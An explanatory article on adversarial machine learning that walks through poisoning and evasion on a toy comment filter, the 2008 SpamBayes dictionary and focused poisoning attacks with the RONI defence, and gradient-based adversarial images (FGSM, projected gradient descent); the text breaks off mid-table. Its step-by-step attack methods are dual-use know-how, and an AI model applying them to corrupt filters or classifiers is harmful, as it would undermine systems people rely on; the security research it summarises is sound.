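# Attacks that turn a machine learning system's own learning against it

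## How learning systems are trained and used, and where an attacker can reach them

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Programmers collect the examples, and a procedure called training turns them into a model, a function that takes an input, such as an e-mail or a photograph, and returns an output, such as "spam" or "castle". Spam filters, face recognition and chatbots all work this way. Since the model learns its behaviour from the examples, anyone who can influence them has some influence over what it does. No set of examples covers everything, so a model always gets some inputs wrong, and attackers can search for those inputs.

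Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that use these two openings. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, limits the field to attacks on the statistical, data-based side of learning systems. Attacks on the underlying computers and networks belong to ordinary cybersecurity. According to the taxonomy, researchers were fooling spam filters with altered messages in 2004, and the first attack through training data came in 2006, against a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

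### Training and inference in one small filter

Suppose a newspaper wants to hide advertisements among the readers' comments on its website. Its filter looks at two numbers for each comment: how many links it contains, and how many words it shares with the headline of the article. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds a constant:

score = w₁ × links + w₂ × headline words + b

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 that the comment is an advertisement. The filter hides the comment if this probability is above 0.5. Training sets the model's three parameters, w₁, w₂ and b, and the filter stores nothing else about advertising.

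A moderator has labelled four old comments, which serve as the training data.

| Comment | Links | Headline words | Moderator's label | Model's estimate after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | advertisement | 0.73 |
| B | 3 | 1 | advertisement | 0.73 |
| C | 0 | 3 | genuine | 0.18 |
| D | 1 | 2 | genuine | 0.38 |

Training begins with all three parameters at zero, so the model gives every comment a probability of 0.5. Improving on that requires a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This is close to zero when that probability is near 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. At the start, the average loss is 0.69.

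The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. For this model, the gradient for each parameter is the model's estimate minus the right answer (1 for an advertisement, 0 for a genuine comment), multiplied by that parameter's input and averaged over the comments. The result is −0.5 for links, +0.5 for headline words and 0 for the constant. One step of size 1 therefore sets w₁ to 0.5 and w₂ to −0.5 and leaves b unchanged, so links now raise the model's estimate that a comment is an advertisement and headline words lower it. The average loss drops to 0.33, and the filter sorts all four comments correctly. In practice, engineers repeat the step many times, until the loss stops falling.

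Bigger models run the same loop. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University, puts the range at anywhere from a few parameters to hundreds of billions. In a neural network they stand for the strengths of connections between simple units. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the general problem as a search for the function f that minimises

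Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

where the sum runs over training examples x with labels y, and ℓ is the loss. The term ρ measures how complicated the function is and λ sets how much that matters, which discourages the model from simply memorising its examples.

After training, the newspaper runs the filter on new comments, a stage called inference. Some owners freeze the parameters at this point, and others keep retraining on the data that has come in since. Either way, the method assumes what Barreno and colleagues call stationarity, meaning that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as the examples it learned from. An attacker who controls part of the training data, or some of the inputs that arrive later, can deliberately break that assumption.

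### What an outsider can reach

The newspaper's training data came from the public, so the public can add to it. An advertiser posts a comment with four links to local charities and no words from the headline. A moderator reads it, finds it harmless and correctly labels it genuine. In the first training step, this comment adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the sum for links, and the four older comments together contribute −2. These cancel, so the weight on links stays at zero, and both advertisements now score below 0.5, at 0.48 and 0.38. Further steps partly correct this, but after the second the weight on links is still only 0.15, compared with 0.74 without the planted comment.

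This is a poisoning attack, in which the attacker puts chosen examples into the data a model learns from. The poison rate, meaning the attacker's share of the training data, is unrealistically high here at one in five, but the mechanism is real. Lohn describes a version called false precedent, in which someone who plans to release malware first circulates a harmless program that resembles it, so that an antivirus product that learns comes to treat such code as safe.

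Real datasets make this easier in one respect, because nobody reads them through. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) compares current data collection to a dragnet and notes that datasets routinely hold millions of samples, many from public sources. Secure storage does not help much if the attacker has already altered the thing being recorded.

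User feedback gives attackers a second way into training. When someone presses a "report as spam" button or rates a chatbot's answer, they produce a label that the owner may train on. This gives an attacker more control than planting a comment does. The advertiser above had to find a comment whose honest label happened to be useful. If the newspaper let readers vote on which comments were advertisements, the advertiser could open a few accounts and choose the labels too.

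An attacker can also reach the inputs at inference, which anybody can supply in most public systems. The properly trained filter gives an advertisement with two links a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73, so it hides the advertisement. If the attacker adds three words from the headline, the score falls to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, so the advertisement appears on the page, though readers can still see what it is. This attack, called evasion, changes the model's input without changing the model. According to Comiter, it works because models learn brittle patterns from a finite amount of data, while an attacker can invent unlimited variations.

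Attackers can also learn from a system's outputs. The advertiser can see whether a comment appeared, and by posting variants can work out how many headline words it takes, without knowing that the filter contains weights. An attacker learns more from each attempt if the service returns its probabilities. Someone who records enough inputs and outputs can build a close copy of the model, a technique Lohn calls model extraction, and then use the copy to look for the model's weaknesses in private.

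Attackers normally can't reach the stored parameters, the training code or the database. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the model and the source code among an attacker's possible capabilities, alongside control of training data, control of inputs and the ability to send queries. An outsider would usually have to break in or be a supplier to get at the parameters or the code. Federated learning is an exception because the training happens on users' own devices, and each device sends back an update to a shared model. Comiter notes that participants control both the data and the algorithm on their devices, so any participant can tamper with the shared model.

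Even an attacker who reaches the model may not defeat the system around it. In Lohn's example, a self-driving car's camera model misreads a stop sign. The car may stop anyway, because its laser or radar has detected crossing traffic or because its instructions forbid crossing a blind junction at speed.

### The ordinary ways into a computer system

Attackers usually get into a company's computers by using inside knowledge or access, deceiving a person, or exploiting an unpatched software flaw. The telecommunications company Verizon publishes an annual count of how breaches happen. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from the twelve months to the end of October 2025, with data from almost a hundred contributors.

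Exploiting software vulnerabilities is now the most common way breaches begin, accounting for 31% of them according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026). Many of those vulnerabilities had fixes available. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those already under attack, and the median full fix took 43 days. Others had no patch when attackers first used them, so organisations with unpatched software were not always careless.

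Phishing, a fraudulent message that gets someone to click a link or type in a password, began 16% of breaches. Another 6% began with pretexting, where the attacker keeps up a conversation under a made-up story, often by telephone.

Inside access is harder to measure. Insiders were involved in 12% of breaches, mostly through mistakes such as sending files to the wrong recipient. Deliberate misuse of access accounts for just under 4%. Outsiders can also use an insider's access. Abuse of credentials, typically a stolen password, was the first step in 13% of breaches and occurred at some stage in 39%.

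These shares do not add up to a whole, because they overlap and because Verizon leaves errors and misuse out of the figures for first steps but counts them in the figures for insiders. They also do not measure how common attacks on learning are, because Verizon records a breach only when data has actually reached someone unauthorised. The advertiser who retrained the newspaper's filter took no data, so that attack would not be counted as a breach.

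### The claim that attacks on learning need none of these

Neither the planted comment nor the pasted headline used any of the three routes. The advertiser knew nobody at the newspaper, and the site's software could have been fully up to date. The moderator's job was to decide whether the comment was an advertisement, and that decision was correct, so missing the reason for the charity links does not make the moderator a deceived person.

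The general claim is that attacks on learning don't require insider knowledge or access, a deceived person, or unpatched software. Seven cases, from a spam filter in 2008 to language model agents in 2026, show how far this is true.

It comes from the two policy papers already introduced. In 2019 Comiter wrote that traditional cyberattacks exploit "bugs" or human mistakes in code, while AI attacks exploit limitations in the learning algorithms themselves and so do not require hacking the target. A year later Lohn wrote that neither poisoning nor evasion requires the attacker to break directly into the machine learning system.

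An attacker who doesn't touch the target system directly may still break in somewhere else. In Lohn's example, attackers make a spy drone misidentify its targets without ever touching the drone, but one of the things they do is break into the company that designed it. The list of ways to poison a model also begins with two ordinary intrusions, hacking the victim's servers to change the database and tricking the victim into downloading a malicious data point. False precedent comes after those, as the less intrusive option. Comiter similarly concedes that many AI attacks become easier once the attacker has the dataset or details of the model, and that getting these often takes a conventional cyberattack, although an attacker can also manage without one.

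The weak version of the claim is that some attack on some learning system succeeds without the three routes, and a toy comment filter is enough to show that. The strong version covers attacks that do serious damage to systems people rely on. It needs evidence, and some people doubt it. The security writer Bruce Schneier, for example, has objected that attackers are more likely to get in through ordinary insecure software.

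Even when a flaw in a model is known, there may be no patch for it. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, that fixing a flaw may require expensive retraining and may not be feasible at all. Retraining for security can also make the model worse at its normal work. An owner may therefore leave a system running with a known flaw. This is better for an attacker than an unpatched server, which someone may soon patch. However, some organisations retrain their models so often that an attack built for one version may fail on the next. Musser and colleagues also draw a less sharp contrast between models and other software than Comiter does. They do not regard the flaws of deep learning models as different in kind from other vulnerabilities, and they found that attacks up to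 2023 had mostly taken place in research settings.

### How researchers classify the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by their stage and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They place poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage, when the model is used for inference. Older papers call attacks on training "causative" and attacks at inference "exploratory", terms from the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues. A backdoor attack involves both stages. The attacker first poisons the training data so that the model behaves differently when an input contains a certain trigger, such as a word or a pattern, and later supplies such an input.

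Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by goal, distinguishing attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the filter. In their example, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends an innocent message made of nearly the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words can hardly distinguish the two, so if it trains on the innocent message first, it may let the spam through. An availability attack makes the filter block so much legitimate mail that the filter becomes useless, and the owner may stop using it.

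The NIST definitions are broader because they cover more than filters. Under them, an integrity violation is any output that serves the attacker's purpose, and an availability breakdown is any interference with other users' timely and reliable access to the system. The taxonomy adds privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model. Attackers often use one of these, model extraction, to prepare for evasion.

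An attack may also aim at one case or at all of them. The advertiser might want to get a single comment through, or to make the filter fail for everybody. Barreno and colleagues call these attacks targeted and indiscriminate, and treat them as two ends of a spectrum. In work on evasion, "targeted" also means that the attacker has chosen which wrong answer the model should give. An untargeted evasion succeeds with any wrong answer.

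The distinction most relevant to the claim is how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and, in the strictest version, its training data and design as well. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or even less. Anything in between is gray-box. A white-box attacker targeting the comment filter can see that each headline word lowers the score by 0.5 and calculate that three are enough, while a black-box attacker has to post comments and observe the results.

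Researchers often deliberately assume that an attacker knows more than a real one would. Barreno and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training algorithm and often something about the training set, because in security it is safer to overestimate an opponent. Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box tests in the same way, as a check against the worst case. A successful white-box attack in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that an outsider could do the same.

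It still has some value as evidence, because an attacker can have white-box knowledge without being an insider. Companies and researchers publish many models, and anyone who downloads one has all its parameters. Comiter describes what an attacker can do with progressively less access. Someone who has the training data but not the model can train a surrogate, a stand-in for the target, and build the attack on that. Attacks built on one model often work on another, a tendency known as transfer. Someone without the data can collect similar data. Comiter's example is a military system that recognises enemy aircraft by their radar signatures. Its owner may guard the dataset perfectly, but the enemy owns the aircraft and can record the signatures itself. An attacker who can't collect similar data can work from the model's outputs, and one without access to those can still resort to trial and error.

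An attacker who knows less about a system has less control over which mistakes it makes. Lohn notes that a picture altered to fool one image classifier has a good chance of fooling others whose design the attacker does not know. But the attacker generally needs more information about those other classifiers to make them commit a particular mistake, such as identifying a face as that of a specific other person.

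## A spam filter ruined by the spam it learned from (2008)

SpamBayes is a free program that learns to recognise junk mail from messages its users have already sorted. By 2008, people had downloaded it more than 700,000 times. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that a stranger could make it useless by sending it spam. The stranger only needed to know what language the victim wrote in, and did not have to know the filter's parameters or read any of the victim's mail.

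This poisoning attack on availability trains the filter to mistake ordinary mail for spam, so it starts hiding messages from colleagues and customers. Spammers usually try to disguise advertisements as ordinary mail, but this attack also benefits them because a user who switches the filter off, or searches the junk folder for lost mail, will see the advertisements.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

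SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include pieces of web addresses and of the message header. It records whether a token occurs in a message and ignores how often. For each word w in the training data it computes a score:

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. The score is the share of spam that contains the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. A word found only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one found only in spam scores 1.

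One message is thin evidence, though, and a word that has appeared once, in a spam message, would already score 1. SpamBayes therefore smooths each score towards a neutral value x:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets the strength of the pull. The defaults are x = 0.5 and s = 1, according to Nelson's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, which repeats and extends the 2008 experiments. With these values, the word seen once in spam scores 0.75, while smoothing hardly changes the score of a word seen in hundreds of messages.

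To judge a whole message, the filter takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests:

S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + S − H) / 2

F is the cumulative chi-square distribution, with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are words. S is the chance that random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each word, would have a product no larger than that of the word scores. Low scores have a tiny product, so S is close to 0, and high scores push S towards 1. H measures the evidence for legitimate mail in the same way. The final score, I, runs from 0 to 1. SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if I is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure in between.

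### What 101 messages do to a word's score

Suppose an organisation trains the filter on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. An attacker then sends 101 messages, each containing every word the organisation is likely to use, and the next round of training includes them as spam. The table shows the scores of two words that had the same low spam score before the attack. It leaves out smoothing, which would change the scores after the attack by less than 0.01.

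| Word | Legitimate messages containing it | Spam containing it, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 500 | 50, then 151 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Rare | 20 | 2, then 103 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

Both words gained 101 appearances in spam. The common word still looks innocent because it had also appeared in 500 legitimate messages, but the rare word had appeared in only 20. Pushing the rare word past 0.5 would take just 19 attack messages, compared with 500 for the common word. In general, rare features are easy to poison because there is little clean data about them to outweigh the poisoned data.

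Fisher's method combines the shifted word scores into a score for each message. Before the attack, a legitimate message with ten such words scores below 0.001, whether the words are common or rare. Afterwards, a message with ten common words scores 0.04 and still arrives, one with five of each scores 0.63 and is marked unsure, and one with ten rare words scores 0.99 and is marked as spam. Any given rare word seldom appears in future mail, so the attacker cannot rely on rare words alone and should include as many words as possible. Adding a word to the attack messages does not change the score of any other word, so the attacker loses nothing by adding more.

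### The dictionary attack on real mail

Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public collection of 39,399 legitimate messages and 52,790 spam messages, built for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Much of the collection is real correspondence from the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages in growing numbers. The attacker could write anything in the body of a message but could not freely choose the header, and the filter was always trained to treat the attack messages as spam.

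In the most realistic version, each attack message contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of Usenet posts. With 101 of these messages, about 1% of the training data, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail as spam or unsure. When Nelson repeated the test for the thesis, the rate was 37%. Using 98,568 words from an English spelling dictionary produced a rate of only 18%, because the dictionary lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in mail. Using just the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words produced 19%. A simulated attack with every possible token, which nobody could send in practice, produced 96%.

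Whether 36% makes a filter useless depends partly on how you count the messages marked unsure. In a smaller test in the thesis, with about 1,000 training messages and 1% poison, the Usenet attack sent 24% of legitimate mail to spam and 29% to unsure. Nelson and colleagues treat the two errors as almost equally bad, since a user has to search both groups for legitimate mail. That seems fair for an office that must not miss a message, but they did not test how many errors real users would tolerate.

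As Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, the 1% figure also needs a caveat, because each attack message is as long as a novel. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the clean messages together, and the dictionary version 7 times as many. Counted in words, the attacker had written more than 85% of the training data. SpamBayes counts messages when it scores a word, so 1% is the right measure of how much poison it takes to ruin the filter, but it is a misleading guide to how easily an administrator would overlook the attack.

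The obvious defense is to limit message length. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the TREC collection had more than 5,000 tokens, although its compilers had removed many attachments. Nelson replies that an attacker can split the dictionary across more messages. That works, but the attacker then has to poison a much larger share of the training data. Putting each of 90,000 words into 101 messages of 5,000 words would take about 1,800 messages, or 15% of the training data.

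### Hiding one expected message

An attacker who knows something about a particular message can block it with far less text. In Nelson and colleagues' example, a company bidding for a contract wants to keep the customer from seeing a rival's bid. It sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees. After the filter is retrained, it treats those words as evidence of spam and hides the bid when it arrives. The rest of the customer's mail is hardly affected, so nobody has a reason to distrust the filter.

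To test this focused attack, the researchers picked 20 legitimate messages as targets and let the simulated attacker guess part of each one. With 300 attack messages added to 5,000 clean ones, the attack changed the label on 60% of the targets when the attacker guessed 30% of the words. The thesis reports a more controlled version of the experiment, which uses only targets of more than 100 tokens and fixes the exact share of words the attacker knows. The results below come from training sets of about 1,000 messages, of which 1%, or roughly ten, were attack messages.

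| Share of the target's words guessed | Labelled legitimate | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The attack can work even when the attacker knows only some of the message's words, because the guessed words' scores move sharply towards spam while the other words become only slightly more innocent. That slight change happens because the total number of spam messages grows while the other words' own counts stay the same. Names and product codes are the easiest to shift because they are rare. Still, an attacker who knows half the words usually gets the message marked unsure, where a careful user would find it. Getting it into the spam folder reliably required knowing nearly all of the text.

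### Correct labels that do harm

The dictionary and focused attacks work even if people label every message correctly, as with the charity links in the newspaper's comment filter. The attack messages are unsolicited mail from unknown senders and may include ordinary advertising along with the extra words, so a person who marks one as spam is right. Nelson points out that checking labels by hand therefore gives no protection.

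SpamBayes works as its designers intended, and the attack does not rely on the program being outdated. BogoFilter, Mozilla's Thunderbird mail client and one part of SpamAssassin use the same learning method. The attack does depend on the owner retraining the filter on mail that strangers have sent. Nelson and colleagues assume retraining about once a week, which filters of this kind need anyway to keep up with changes in spam.

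Whether these attacks require insider knowledge is harder to judge. The dictionary attack requires none, but in the bottom row of the table the attacker has the whole text of a message before it arrives, which few outsiders would. A rival bidder could plausibly know the names and the standard wording, so the realistic version falls somewhere in the middle rows.

Nelson also tested an attack that relies on user error. The attacker copies harmless text from newspapers or books into messages whose headers resemble those of the spam to come. If users accept these messages as legitimate, the filter learns to treat those headers as signs of legitimate mail. When such messages made up 1% of the training data, SpamBayes failed to identify more than 80% of the attacker's later spam, compared with about 10% before the attack. Nelson considers this attack less convincing than the other two because there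 is little reason to expect users to train the filter on arbitrary messages as legitimate mail. So at least for this filter, an attacker could block someone's real mail without deceiving anyone, but had to mislead a user to get spam delivered through poisoning.

### Rejecting harmful messages and moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues built a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests each new message before the filter learns from it. RONI trains one small filter without the message and another with it, then compares their accuracy on other messages whose labels are known. It repeats this on several random samples and rejects any message that lowers accuracy too much. In the first trial, which used training samples of 20 messages, it caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

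In the larger test in the thesis, the defence again caught every dictionary message. After a Usenet attack, it raised the share of legitimate mail that the filter labelled correctly from 47% to 95%. This time, however, it also threw out about 3% of ordinary messages. With no attack under way, it reduced accuracy on legitimate mail from 97% to 95% but raised accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%. Retraining for every message takes a lot of computing. Nelson also warns that the defence could slow the filter's learning, because a new type of spam may look harmful simply by being unfamiliar.

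RONI mostly failed against the focused attack. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even then, only 21% of the targets got through as legitimate. RONI mostly failed because it measures harm on mail the owner already has, while the focused attack harms a message that has not arrived yet.

Attackers can also evade the defence by keeping the measurable harm from their poison below its threshold. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes targeted poison built this way, most of which escaped the defence. A stricter threshold would catch more of it but also discard more legitimate data. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) adds that the method uses samples inefficiently, a serious drawback when each sample requires training another model.

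The other defence leaves the poison in and moves the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail and spam alike, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even when both are above the old limits. The defence trains a filter on half the data, scores the other half, and sets new thresholds where they best separate the two kinds. With these thresholds, SpamBayes labelled no legitimate messages as spam and only a moderate number as unsure. However, it also labelled almost all the spam as unsure, even with 1% poison, so a user would have lost most of the benefit of having a filter.

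### Did spammers really do this?

People who worked on spam filtering had been arguing for years before these experiments about whether poisoning a filter worked. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that companies' opinions matched the products they sold. Process Software, which sold a filter based on word probabilities, as SpamBayes is, said poisoning had little effect. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, said it worked. Paul Graham, whose 2002 essay had made filters based on word probabilities popular, agreed with Process Software. He argued that the words that most strongly mark a person's mail as legitimate are the names of their friends and the terms they use at work, which a spammer can't guess.

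Part of the confusion was that "poisoning" covered two different things. Most of the early work added innocent words to an advertisement to get it delivered, which is evasion. In a test by Graham-Cumming, random words got only 0.04% of the altered spam through. Stern, Mason and Shepherd anticipated Nelson's attack in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004). They added 100 words, drawn from the thousand most common in English, to the body of every spam message in a test collection. Precision, the share of messages labelled spam that were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%.

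Stern and colleagues doubted that such poisoning would happen in practice. All the biggest spammers would have to take part, but any who dropped out would get more of their mail delivered than the rest, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Filters with a long clean history would also take a long time to spoil. Graham-Cumming reviewed this and other evidence and concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

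The 2008 result weakens both objections. One sender with 1% of the messages could do the damage alone, even when the filter also learned from 10,000 clean messages. Graham's point about private words still holds against the dictionary attack, since no dictionary contains the names of a stranger's friends, but private words offer no protection from a rival who knows those names.

None of this shows that spammers used the attack. When the 2008 paper appeared, Mason (2008) wrote in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, that its attack was very similar to the 2004 attack, which Mason had not seen spammers use in the four years since. Mason suggested limiting the number of tokens learned from each message, and thought RONI might be worth adding anyway.

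Nelson's thesis includes four odd messages that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010. They are strings of words such as "bladderwort" and "codebreak", with no sales pitch. Nelson takes them as strong evidence of possible attacks, but they could equally be failed attempts to evade filters or tests of which addresses work. Nelson did not see enough of them to poison a large commercial service.

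Better evidence that spammers attack training came later, but from attacks with the opposite aim. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's defences against abuse, reports at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping to get more of it delivered. Getting spam delivered suits a spammer's business better than blocking other people's mail. These attacks also used false labels, while Nelson's used true ones. The dictionary attack is therefore strong evidence of what an outsider could do to SpamBayes, but weak evidence that real spammers attacked filters this way.

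### From counting words to following a gradient

Anyone who understands the SpamBayes formula can see which words to send. For most models the best poison is harder to see, but Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) found a way to calculate it in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine separates two classes by placing a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. The attack starts with a real but mislabeled example. It uses the gradient of the model's loss on a separate set of data to change the example's features slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the model and repeats. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 clean training images, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The method assumes that the attacker knows the training data and chooses the poisoned example's label, which is much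 more than the SpamBayes attacker needed. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may not be able to choose the label in a spam filter, where users supply the labels.

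## Image classifiers fooled by changes people cannot see

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Lohn gave one a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University, and it returned "castle" at 85.8%. That was a reasonable answer, because the list had no label for a university. Lohn then ran a program that made many changes to the picture, all too small for a person to see, and the classifier returned "triceratops" at 99.9%.

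The program used published methods and ran on a graphics processor that Google provides for free. The classifier, MobileNetV2, is free to download, so Lohn had all its parameters without being an insider. The attack didn't depend on human error or outdated software. Lohn also tried other attacks and models, and reports that they would have worked just as well.

This was still a white-box attack, and many owners keep their parameters secret.

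### Using the training procedure on the picture

Training uses the gradient to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls. The attack holds the parameters fixed, calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

The newspaper's comment filter shows the difference. For one comment, the gradient for an input is the model's estimate minus the right answer, multiplied by that input's weight. An advertisement with two links gets an estimate of 0.73, and the right answer is 1. The gradient is about +0.13 for headline words (−0.27 × −0.5) and −0.13 for links (−0.27 × 0.5). Adding headline words or removing links raises the loss. The advertiser wants to keep the links and so adds headline words.

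A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a classifier 150,528 inputs, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Nobody could guess which way to change each one, but the software that trains neural networks already calculates gradients through every layer, and it can calculate them for all 150,528 inputs in one pass.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples" for the pictures this produces. They looked for the smallest change r that would give a picture x a chosen wrong label l:

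minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every input staying between 0 and 1

The smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label is hard to find exactly, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for that label. The resulting changes made AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file.

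Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much quicker method, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the parameters, y the correct label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the inputs. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, +1 or −1, so every input moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. After one such step, a network misclassified 87% of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97%.

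Attackers now usually take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π returns any input that has moved more than ε from its original value to within that limit. This method is projected gradient descent, which Lohn used. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "triceratops", the attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the step, so that the loss for that label falls.

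### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of its 150,528 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01, and the inputs range from 0 to 1. An attacker may change each input by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

If every change follows the sign of its weight, each one adds 0.01/255 to the score, and together they add 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. With the logistic function from the comment filter, that would raise a picture's probability from 5% to 95%. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 0.015, which leaves the probability at 5%. To shift the score by 5.9 with random signs, each input would typically have to move 388 times as far, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

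Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the attack moves the score by εmn while changing no input by more than ε. Random changes move the score only in proportion to √n.

This explains a result from 2013. Szegedy and colleagues fooled a small network on every training image of handwritten digits with an average change of 0.058, while random noise of size 0.1 fooled it on none and noise of size 0.3 on 5%. It also explains why simple models can be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a purely linear model that distinguished threes from sevens and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Researchers had previously suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused the vulnerability.

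Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. When they changed an image of a digit by increasing amounts along the attack direction, the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines. However, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that attacks with many steps work better than attacks with one, which would not happen if networks were fully linear.

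The argument also takes the weights as given. If a model with more inputs had proportionally smaller weights, εmn would not grow. The sum also does not show why training produces weights that respond so strongly to patterns people don't notice.

### Are adversarial examples errors or useful patterns?

Some researchers blame this weakness on the number of dimensions itself. Suppose the inputs follow independent bell curves in 150,528 dimensions, and a classifier gets only one input in a thousand wrong. A theorem about such distributions guarantees that at least half of all inputs lie within 3.1 standard deviations of an error, whatever the shape of the region where the classifier errs. A typical input lies 388 standard deviations from the centre, so changing an input by less than 1% of that distance is enough to cause an error for at least half of inputs.

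Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so photographs do not fill space in this way. Classifiers that take pictures of the same size also have the same number of inputs, yet some resist attack far better than others. High dimension allows adversarial examples to exist, but those differences must come from something about the individual model.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the attack exploits real information. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

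E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature can be useful without being robust. For example, a faint texture that people never notice might appear in most photographs of cats and help a classifier recognise them, but an attacker could easily add or remove it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage the model from using such features.

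To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture so that an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled it to match. For example, a picture of a cat altered to be classified as "deer" was also labelled "deer", though a person would still see a cat. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

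In one version they chose the wrong labels at random. In another they always changed a given label to the same wrong one, such as cat to deer, so that the features a person could see would lead a classifier to the wrong answer. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10 and from a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Pictures used for training | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
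|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
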